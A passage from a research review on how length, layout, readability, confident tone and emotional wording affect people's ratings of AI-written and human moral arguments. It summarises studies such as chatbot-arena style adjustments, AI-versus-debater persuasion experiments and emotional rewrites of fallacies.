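Ease of reading also seemed to affect moral judgments. In *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) had each participant read six short descriptions of moral violations, three in an easy font and three in a harder one. The violations included a man punching another in a bar, a family eating its dead dog, and a teacher burning the Australian flag in class (quoted in the blog post *The Deceptiveness of Sin*, 2009). Participants rated a violation as less wrong when it was unexpectedly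 easy to read than when it was unexpectedly hard. This seemed to be because easy print softened their judgments, rather than because hard print made them harsher.

These texts described acts without arguing about them, so it is difficult to say what the result would mean for an argument. If ease of reading makes claims seem truer, smoother writing in a passage explaining why robbery is wrong should make the robbery seem worse. But if ease of reading makes violations seem milder, the robbery should seem less bad, which would work against the passage's conclusion.

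The effect of reading ease on moral judgment may not be real. *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?* (Nadarevic and Kroneisen, 2020) reports five studies with 694 participants in total. The studies varied the background behind the text, then the font, then the spacing between words, and used breaches of convention as well as moral violations. None of them reproduced the effect, but participants' emotional responses to the scenarios strongly affected their ratings.

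For moral judgments too, the effect of repetition has replicated better than the effect of print legibility. A registered report, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, confirmed that people condemn a false headline less after seeing it repeatedly. Ease of processing may not be the reason, because repetition may also dull people's outrage, and Nadarevic and Kroneisen's results suggest that emotion matters a good deal.

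### Print, wording and errors

Experiments that compare human and machine texts normally show both in the same font, so legibility can't explain why readers prefer one, even if every experiment above had replicated. Varying legibility is useful mainly for testing the theory, because researchers can change the print without changing the argument. Machine prose differs from human prose in its wording and has fewer mistakes.

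Wording is hard to change without also changing meaning, but one of the neater attempts used rhyme. According to *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. Rhyme adds no evidence, so the wording itself influenced how true the aphorisms seemed. But an aphorism is a single sentence, and readers of a moral argument also have to follow how one claim supports another.

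Longer rewrites often change the meaning. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) illustrates how wording can make a sentence harder to read by contrasting "The cat sat on the mat" with a long-winded version supposed to mean exactly the same thing. But the long version adds that the cat was behaving as cats typically do when they seek comfort, and that it sat in the centre of a woven mat. In a moral argument, additions like these could be new premises.

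Misspellings may slow the reader down, or they may suggest that the writer was careless. Neither effect seems essential to the machine's advantage, since GPT-4 led in Aharoni's experiment even with the grammar corrected on both sides, and typos did not predict agreement in Garcia's.

Text that is easy to read might also make readers less likely to catch a mistake in the reasoning. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that people noticed the false premise more often when the question was in a font that was hard to read. This is close to the worry that polished writing hides a bad argument's faults. However, people also gave fewer correct answers to questions without a trick when the font was hard to read,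 so it may have made them more hesitant in general. Some later researchers have found no link between hard print and careful thinking.

### Machine arguments that are harder to read

Carrasco-Farré found that machine arguments were harder to read than human ones, which suggests that easy reading isn't what makes them attractive. The data came from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which participants stated how far they agreed with a claim, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, before and after reading an argument for it. The analysis covered 672 responses to arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, and 522 responses to arguments by people.

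One measure of difficulty was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Claude's arguments averaged 13.26 on reading difficulty and the human ones 12.16. The difference is statistically significant but modest. Three more words per sentence, or one extra syllable in every eleven words, would be enough to produce it. Claude's vocabulary was also more varied, scoring 111 against 103 on a measure of how unpredictable the words in a text are.

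Claude's arguments were harder to read, but the Anthropic researchers had found that they changed people's minds about as much as the human ones did. Difficulty may still have made them less persuasive, with something else making up for it. Claude used more moral vocabulary, for example, and its reasons may have been better. Carrasco-Farré did not set out to establish cause and effect. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites his result alongside a 2023 study by Bai and colleagues, who found arguments by an earlier model more logical and factual than human ones.

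Reading difficulty also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told Claude to write as an expert in persuasion, its text did not differ in grade level from the human writers' text.

The finding of equal persuasiveness concerned one model from 2024, but it wasn't an isolated result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and people, though results varied a lot between studies. Models are more persuasive in some settings, including against people with an incentive to persuade, as Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

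A more basic problem is that these formulas don't measure how easy a text feels to read. Shuffling an argument's sentences makes it much harder to follow but doesn't change its grade level. Claude's arguments could have had longer words and sentences than the human ones and still been easier to follow, if their points came in a better order.

Carrasco-Farré suggests that readers may instead take the effort an argument demands as a sign of its substance. Fluency theory allows for this, because what people conclude from difficulty depends on what they think causes it. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the usual effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood. Someone who expects serious moral philosophy to be hard to read could likewise mistake difficult prose for depth, or could decide that the writer is confused or showing off.

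### What happens when a model polishes an argument

Huber and Niklaus's rewriting study suggests that when language models polish a text, they make it harder to read in some respects and easier in others. The larger models lowered the texts' reading-ease scores, whereas the smaller ones raised them. Llama 3.1 used more words of four to six syllables and fewer short ones. It also added more phrases that give detail about a noun, such as "Llama 3.1" in "the largest model, Llama 3.1, performs best".

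The longer texts became simpler in structure after rewriting. Huber and Niklaus used a program that draws a tree showing how each part of a text supports or elaborates on another, and the trees became shallower. They take this to mean that the texts were easier to understand, but the trees may be shallower partly because the rewritten texts were shorter and had fewer parts to arrange.

The paper's finding that long words increased is firmer than its findings on sentence length and readability. In one place it reports that sentences got shorter, and in another that they got longer. It also concludes that the longer words did not harm readability, even though reading-ease scores fell for the larger models.

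Huber and Niklaus's two reviewers compared versions of an argument without knowing which was Llama's. They usually preferred Llama's, so they often chose the text with the longer words. This agrees with Carrasco-Farré's finding that harder wording need not put readers off. Both reviewers had a background in computer science, and they compared only 20 texts from each collection.

The study also had models score the persuasiveness and coherence of each text before and after rewriting. Some of the essays existed in several drafts because students had revised them with expert feedback. For Llama 3.1 and one other model, second drafts gained more from rewriting than first drafts, though first drafts should have gained the most if rewriting mainly repaired clumsy prose. Human readers might have scored the texts differently.

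Some evidence suggests that polishing a text can also help its writer outside rating experiments. *Persuasion Games using Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Shin and colleagues in which consumers who used ChatGPT to refine their complaints were more likely to obtain redress from financial institutions. But a refined complaint may state the facts more completely as well as more smoothly, and an institution's decision to grant redress is not a judgment about the quality of the reasoning.

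A better test would make one kind of change at a time. Researchers could correct the spelling in one copy of an argument, simplify the wording in another, and improve the order of the sentences in a third, then ask people to rate the reasoning. Spelling would be the easiest to isolate, because correcting it almost never changes a premise. Simplifying the wording would need more care, since replacing "autonomy" with "freedom" could change what the argument claims.

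## How much do length and layout add to a rating?

In an experiment published in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave people either three or nine arguments for a proposal, which were either strong or weak. Readers with little at stake responded mainly to the number of arguments, agreeing more with nine than with three, while those with much at stake responded mainly to the arguments' strength.

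In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) explain the first result by proposing that people may learn to treat length itself as a sign of a good case if compelling messages have usually been longer and more detailed than weak ones.

The second result is less informative than it looks because, as in the exam experiment described earlier, "strong" arguments were defined as those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) cites Daniel O'Keefe's objection that the theory can hardly fail such a test. If strength had made no difference to careful readers, researchers would have blamed their choice of arguments. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken add in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that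 these strong arguments mixed how desirable a policy's effects would be with how probable they were. Neither objection applies to the result about number, because the arguments can simply be counted. But nine arguments also contain more content than three, so a reader who prefers nine may have a good reason.

### Picking the longer argument

Length also predicts which arguments people find convincing in online debates. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, used 11,650 pairs of one-paragraph arguments about abortion, gay marriage, spanking and other topics. The arguments in each pair took the same side, and annotators had chosen the more convincing one. Always picking the longer argument matched the annotators' choice 77.3% of the time.

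An earlier program that used many hand-built text features did barely better, at 78.1%. Its accuracy rose and fell across topics with that of the length rule (r = .96), so it may have learned little besides length. The best program reached 82.5% while ignoring word order. It can't distinguish "the act is wrong because it causes harm" from "the act causes harm because it is wrong", so predicting these judgments takes very little grasp of reasoning.

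The annotators may still have paid attention to reasoning, since people with more reasons to give usually write more. When researchers examined the annotators' explanations, the most common was that the winning argument had more details, facts or examples, gave more or better reasons, or went deeper. Unfortunately, this category doesn't separate more reasons from better reasoning.

One way to remove the effect of length is to cut both texts to the same size. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) did this in *Winning Arguments* with replies on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. If a feature of the wording still predicts success after the cut, something other than length must explain it. But the cut also removes any reasons that came late in the longer reply, so it can't show what length alone contributes.

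### How chatbot rankings adjust for style

The largest collections of votes on machine-written text come from sites where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots, and vote for the better one. Few of the answers are moral arguments, but the votes are numerous enough to estimate the effects of length and layout separately. The sites rank chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength score and predicts the winner from the gap between scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, added style to the model. With a single style feature, the formula is:

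logit P(A beats B) = strength A − strength B + b × (style difference)

P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers chatbot A's answer. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). It is zero when both answers are equally likely to win and positive when A's is more likely to win. The two strengths describe how well the chatbots do when their answers have the same style. The style difference is how much more of the feature A's answer has, and the coefficient b measures how strongly that difference affects the vote. A computer estimates b and all the strengths together by finding the values that best fit the votes.

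For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

It then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the comparisons. Length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Because of the division, a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

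Suppose chatbot A has a strength of 0.1 and chatbot B a strength of 0.3. A answers a question in 600 tokens and B in 400, so the relative difference is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. If the standard deviation of this figure is 0.25, A's answer is 0.8 standard deviations longer. LMSYS estimated b for length at 0.249, which gives:

logit P(A beats B) = 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.249 × 0.8 ≈ 0

Chatbot A, the weaker one, should win half the votes. If the answers were equally long, the logit would be −0.2 and A would win only 45%.

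LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) gives newer coefficients from the same site and also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone. The most recent coefficients come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project in which AI agents trained ten chatbots, and people at a conference and online compared the results in two rounds. The table gives the coefficients, with 95% intervals where reported.

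| Votes | Length | List items | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| RSI Arena, early October 2026 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| RSI Arena, mid-October 2026 | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

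On the 2024 figures, if two chatbots were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes, while one with one standard deviation more bold text would win only 50.5%. In Aharoni's experiment, GPT-4's passages were a quarter longer than those they were compared with. With the spread assumed in the example, that difference would raise their share of votes from 50% to about 53%, although people may weigh length differently when they judge moral explanations.

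The 2026 estimates come from only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, and they are unstable. Bold text seemed to matter in the first round but not in the second, and only lists had a clearly positive coefficient in both.

Length looks more powerful in unadjusted figures. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But 2,000 tokens is a large gap, roughly 1,500 words, and these figures also include any tendency for better chatbots to write more.

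Users of Scale AI's site also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users saw the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that something it did not measure could explain the link.

### Headings, lists and bold text

Long answers also tend to have more lists and more bold text, so a study that tests one feature at a time will partly measure the effects of the others. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows the size of this problem using 137,113 votes from a French government site. The table gives the increase in an answer's odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

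| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |

An 11% increase in the odds turns an even contest into about 52.6 to 47.4. The increase for length in the full analysis was 8.3%, smaller than for bold text. In Chatbot Arena, length was by far the most important of the four features. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference between two answers without dividing it by their total. But the difference in which feature matters most is a reason not to apply any single coefficient to moral arguments.

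Length also had a larger effect among shorter answers, where the odds rose by 44.6% per standard deviation, than among longer ones, where they rose by 6.3%. The median answer was 691 tokens, so many of the "shorter" answers were still far longer than the passages in most experiments on moral arguments. If the pattern holds for even shorter texts, a few extra words could matter more in those experiments than in a chatbot ranking.

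Readability had no significant effect under two of the three formulas the researchers tried and a small effect under the third. This fits the earlier evidence that easy wording doesn't explain the appeal of machine prose. Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than any layout feature, raising the odds by 16.8%. In Carrasco-Farré's analysis, Claude's arguments had more varied vocabulary than the human ones, though this variety may partly reflect more specific content.

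Some of the largest estimates for bold text came from subjects close to moral argument. In analyses that adjusted only for other formatting, bold text raised the odds by 63.7% in questions about politics and government and by 43.9% in questions about law and justice, compared with 22.3% overall. The increase for society and social issues was 21.6%, close to the overall figure. Estimates for the smaller subject groups were imprecise, so the ranking of subjects may be partly due to chance.

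Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In a formatting-only analysis, it raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after one question and by 7.4% when they voted after several. Perhaps people who engage more with a chatbot pay less attention to its layout. People also chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with.

### Bias or quality?

The formula removes the part of the vote that correlates with style, whether or not style caused it. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site, now called Arena, extended the method in May 2026 to two other influences, one of which was a preference for the answer on the left. That preference is plainly a bias, because an answer's side of the screen is unrelated to its quality. Differences in length may reflect real differences in quality.

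In *chatbot arena analysis* (Liu, 2026), a blogger's study of about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes, word count was the best of 11 style features at predicting the winner. Its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the two chatbots had similar overall win rates. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of length came from stronger chatbots writing longer answers. But length may itself have raised some chatbots' win rates, which would make win rates a circular measure of strength.

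The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for stable differences between chatbots, but it can't account for a chatbot writing more when it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether style control makes rankings agree better with independent tests of ability, as it should if it mostly removes bias. They compared rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests and covered 38 of their chatbots. The unadjusted ranking correlated with the index at .717. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to .703, and also adjusting for length and language lowered it to .635. Formatting control also lowered the correlation with the other six tests they used, although none of these differences was statistically clear.

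So style control may remove some quality along with the bias, and so may the length penalties that some developers use in training. But the tests in this comparison measure abilities such as mathematics and coding. An answer's length could reflect ability in those fields and still be a poor guide to the quality of a moral argument. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

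### Longer explanations for answers that are no better

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read a language model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and judge how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

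This study is better evidence of length bias than the chatbot votes, because its questions had correct answers to check against. Participants trusted longer explanations more than they should have. However, the result concerns confidence in factual answers, and moral arguments can rarely be checked against a known answer. The longer explanations may also have contained more information about the subject without helping participants judge whether the answer was right.

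In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors, bad grammar, or being too short. The answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Some preference for longer answers is reasonable, since a very short one may leave out what the reader needs. It's harder to defend preferring a false answer to a true one with grammatical mistakes, unless the mistakes make the true one hard to understand.

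### More words or more claims?

Longer texts may do better because they contain more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reports that more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their views moved by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Models that put more facts into their answers persuaded people more. Tailoring answers to the person had little effect.

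The instructions and training that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Denser responses therefore contained more statements that looked like evidence, but not necessarily more good evidence.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and a partly different team then limited how much a model could write. The human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who argued for UK policies in text chats. Their messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, and the AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

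Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers also tested an AI limited to human speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

People rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points out of 100 weaker than the unrestricted AI's, and their ratings of how much they had learned were lower by a similar amount. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much.

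The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the restriction caused the drop in perceived argument strength. But it also made messages shorter and slower and cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and any of these changes could have caused the drop.

When the researchers included both word count and number of claims in one statistical model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness when claims were measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. The researchers offer three explanations. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that moves a particular reader, or readers may treat the number of claims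 itself as a cue. Only the last would be the kind of bias Petty and Cacioppo described.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The coached debaters must have compensated in some other way, perhaps by choosing better points.

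Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and inaccurate claims were just as strongly linked to people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

### Padding, claims and good reasons

The death-penalty argument from the first section can grow in several ways. The table shows three sentences that someone might add to it.

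| Addition | Example | Proper effect on a rating of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "This right, it must be stressed, belongs to every human being." | None |
| A further claim | "France abolished the death penalty in 1981." | None, unless it supports the conclusion |
| A good reason | "Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and nobody can undo an execution." | An increase |

All three make the argument longer, and a word count doesn't distinguish them. The chatbot votes and the collection of debate arguments therefore can't show how much each one affects ratings. Petty and Cacioppo's experiment can separate the number of arguments from their strength, at least as the researchers defined it, but not padding from additional claims.

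In Landes and colleagues' experiment with filler, described earlier, people rated advice with sensible reasons above advice of similar length that merely restated the dilemma. So sensible reasons raise a rating more than the same amount of filler does. But the experiment had no short version without the filler, so it can't show whether padding raises a rating at all. Steyvers and colleagues did vary length, and their result makes such an effect plausible, but they measured confidence in facts rather than judgments of moral arguments.

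The debater study can separate the effect of word count from that of claims, and the effect of true claims from that of false ones, but only by correlation. It can't identify good reasons, because it checks only whether claims are accurate. The sentence about France would pass that check even though it doesn't help show that executions are wrong.

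## Does a confident or emotional tone hide weak reasoning?

A confident or emotional tone sometimes hides weak reasoning. Raters overlooked more errors in machine-written answers that sounded assertive, and readers were worse at identifying fallacies after a model added emotional language. But the raters were checking facts, and the fallacies were short textbook examples not chosen for their moral content. When researchers varied a chatbot's tone before it gave moral advice, tone alone had little effect on how people saw the chatbot.

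### When confidence is informative

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. The habit makes sense if the speaker sounds confident more often when right than when wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference a confident tone should make:

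odds that the claim is right, given a confident tone = odds beforehand × (r / w)

Here r is the share of a speaker's right claims that sound confident, and w is the share of their wrong claims that do. Suppose a colleague sounds sure of 80% of their right claims and 20% of their wrong ones. Then r / w is 4, and a claim that seemed as likely to be wrong as right becomes 80% likely to be right when the colleague sounds sure of it. If a speaker sounds sure of everything, r / w is 1 and listeners learn nothing from the tone about whether a claim is right.

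*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* reports three experiments in which the confidence heuristic worked well. Pairs of people had to agree on a target, such as a face or a shape, and only one of them had strong information about it. The better-informed members tended to be more confident, which made them persuasive. In one experiment, half the pairs talked face to face and the rest used instant messaging. The researchers expected text to weaken the effect because it removes eye contact and tone of voice. But according to The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, the heuristic worked equally well over text, which suggests that written words alone can convey confidence.

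Suggesting an answer first was also persuasive, even when the speaker's evidence was weak. Members with strong evidence went first on almost three times as many trials as those with weak evidence, so going first was a fair sign of knowledge. A chatbot replies within seconds whether or not its answer is good, so its speed is not a sign of knowledge.

The pairs also shared a goal, with money at stake, so neither member had anything to gain by bluffing. A model's case for an assigned conclusion is different, because the user can get an equally confident case for the opposite conclusion a minute later. For such text, r / w should be close to 1.

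### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

The heuristic of trusting confident speakers would be safer if they lost credibility whenever they were wrong, because they would then have a reason not to bluff. There is good evidence that they do lose credibility when the error is obvious. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) gave people testimony about a car accident. According to The Psychologist, participants first found the confident witness more credible. After they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney and colleagues think people were judging calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

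People do not always penalize overconfidence. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. People may judge witnesses differently because a witness's mistake is easy to notice, whereas overconfidence in forecasts shows up only when someone compares many forecasts with what happened.

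Errors in moral claims are even harder to expose. A record of the witness's movements can show that the witness is wrong, but no record can show that an advocate is wrong to insist that the state may never execute anyone. An opponent can only offer another argument, and the reader may decide that the opponent is mistaken. A confident writer can still lose credibility over a false statistic or a contradiction, but someone who keeps the facts straight and is overconfident only about the moral premises may never lose credibility for it.

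Another kind of correction doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Pozzi and Mazzarella found in *Speaker trustworthiness* that a confident speaker who turned out to be right still lost trust if the confidence had rested on weak evidence. Readers of a moral argument could apply the same standard by asking whether the reasons justify the tone. But they would have to recognize weak reasons, and a confident tone might impair that ability.

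Even a visible loss of trust may not reduce an adviser's influence. Landes and colleagues told 490 UK adults that they were helping to test a new model called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. It gave some participants useful advice on everyday problems and gave the others advice that was close to useless. The useless adviser's suggestions to one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work included interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful adviser at 38.0 on average and that of the useless one at −33.4.

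Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma that participants had already judged, such as whether to break the promise to sell the laptop. Participants' answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. The adviser's record made no significant difference to this change, even though participants had rated the useless adviser lower. That adviser's quality rating also recovered to 0.6 after this single answer. The experiment concerned moral judgments, but it isn't a direct test of the confidence heuristic because the useless adviser's earlier advice had been absurd rather than confidently mistaken.

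### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested directly whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used a hidden instruction to make the model respond either authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, or with caution and uncertainty, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Other instructions made the language simpler or more complex. One sentence was enough to change a model's tone, so its tone may have little to do with its knowledge.

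Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers also marked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Compared with the researchers, the crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. The pattern was the same for inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresented something in the request.

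A cautious tone seems to have made the crowd workers suspicious. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, since the people doing the marking also had a hypothesis about the result. The crowd workers' marks had problems too. As an attention check, the workers sometimes saw an answer to a different question. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression early and let it influence their judgment of each fault.

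Complex language did not have the same effect as assertiveness. The crowd workers' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with the use of long words and technical terms, even though the researchers found fewer such errors in the more complex answers.

These findings all come from factual tasks, so applying them to moral arguments takes some guesswork. Assertiveness had no significant effect on how many self-contradictions raters reported. Readers can spot a self-contradiction in the text itself but have to look up a fact to check it, so tone may matter most when a claim is hard to check. If so, tone should sway readers more on a moral argument's disputed premises, which they cannot look up, than on the steps from premises to conclusion.

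### Would hedging help?

If confident prose makes readers too trusting, models could state their uncertainty more often, but hedges are useful only if they appear mainly where the answer is unreliable. The cautious instruction in Hosking's experiment was to sound unsure about everything, so readers could not use the models' hedges to find particular errors.

It also increased refusals to answer from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing lowered ratings more than any other fault. Cautious answers got the worst ratings for overall quality. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of .68. This may be because raters like assertive prose, or because good answers come across as assertive. Either way, a developer who wants high ratings has little incentive to make a model hedge.

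Hedging helps readers more when it matches how likely the model is to be right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, rewording explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped participants tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The questions were factual, so the researchers could check the answers. Disputed moral premises can't be checked in the same way, so nobody can say how often a well-calibrated writer should sound sure about them.

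Hedging a moral argument can also change what it claims. "You must keep your promise" is a stronger claim than "you should probably keep your promise" and needs stronger reasons, so a reader who finds the hedged version better supported may be right. Confidence is a surface feature only when it comes from wording that doesn't change the strength of the conclusion, such as "it is perfectly clear that".

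### Adding emotion to a fallacy

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, studied whether emotional language makes bad reasoning harder to detect. They started with short fallacious arguments from educational websites. The fallacies were generalizing from too few cases, attacking a person instead of a claim, appealing to popularity, mistaking one thing for the cause of another, and arguing in a circle. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them as pets.

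Eight language models then rewrote arguments like these to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. They could add a personal story or a mental image, use vivid language, or swap in loaded words. In the ferret argument, a model kept the original sentence unchanged and added one about the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room.

Two students compared 200 rewrites with the originals to check whether the reasoning had stayed the same. They judged that 89% preserved the reasoning from evidence to claim, and they disagreed on only two of the 20 rewrites that both assessed. Rewrites that used vivid language preserved the reasoning only 74% of the time, so Chen and colleagues dropped that technique. They also kept only the four models that did best overall. Of the 12 remaining combinations of model and technique, 11 had perfect scores, though on only about half a dozen rewrites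 each. The 200 rewrites were a trial batch, and the students did not check the 800 that readers later saw.

The published examples suggest that the check was rather lenient. In one, someone argues that paranormal activity is real because they have experienced it. The model added a new, though weak, premise: a story about exploring a haunted hotel and capturing "some compelling evidence". In another, the model changed people who "don't like" K-pop to people who "hate" it, which changes whom the claim is about.

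In the main experiment, three people judged each of 1,000 arguments (200 originals and the 800 rewrites). They named the fallacy or chose "none", rated how convincing the argument was, and reported which emotion they felt most strongly. The table gives F1 scores for how well they identified the type of fallacy. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed fallacies and wrong labels. Convincingness is in standard deviations above or below the average, and the last column comes from the trial batch.

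| Version | Identifying the fallacy (F1) | Convincingness | Average words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 | – |
| Mental image | 0.505 | 0.012 | 19.8 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 | 4.5 |
| Personal story | 0.468 | 0.096 | 24.5 |

On average, the score fell by 14.5% of its original value. The share of arguments that readers labelled as fallacious at all fell less, from about 91% to 86%. Every argument in the experiment was fallacious, so this smaller drop doesn't show whether emotion made readers less able to tell good reasoning from bad or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy. Including some sound arguments would have separated these possibilities.

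Length doesn't seem to explain the result, because a few loaded words lowered readers' scores about as much as a whole story did. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words are effective because they are within the faulty reasoning, whereas an added sentence leaves the original argument intact and easy to inspect. They also found that readers did better the more words a rewrite added, but this fits poorly with the result for stories, which added the most words and had the lowest average score.

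The rewrites were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Readers gave most arguments the lowest possible rating for convincingness, and the average was 1.67 out of 5. So emotional language did little to persuade readers, but it made it harder for them to say what was wrong with an argument, which is a problem for anyone who has to judge its reasoning.

Which emotion mattered is less certain, because readers often did not feel the intended emotion and reported no emotion for about half of the arguments. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped the results by what readers said they felt. Readers who felt fear scored lowest at identifying fallacies (0.283), followed by those who felt sadness (0.337), no emotion (0.437) and enjoyment (0.528). Readers who felt fear did significantly worse than those who felt no emotion, and the same comparison for sadness narrowly missed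 significance. Readers who felt enjoyment did significantly better than those who felt fear or sadness, but not significantly better than those who felt no emotion.

Fear might have impaired people's reasoning, but poor reasoning could also have made them more afraid, because a reader who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to fear what it describes. The researchers did not control which emotions each person felt, so either explanation is possible.

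A further difficulty is that emotion can be appropriate in a moral argument. Chen and colleagues point out that fear is justified when the house is on fire. A description of what a prisoner suffers during a botched execution will upset readers, but it is also relevant, and removing it to make the argument calmer would remove a reason. Loaded words are more clearly a surface feature, at least when a neutral word would make the same claim.

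### Warm and competent advisers

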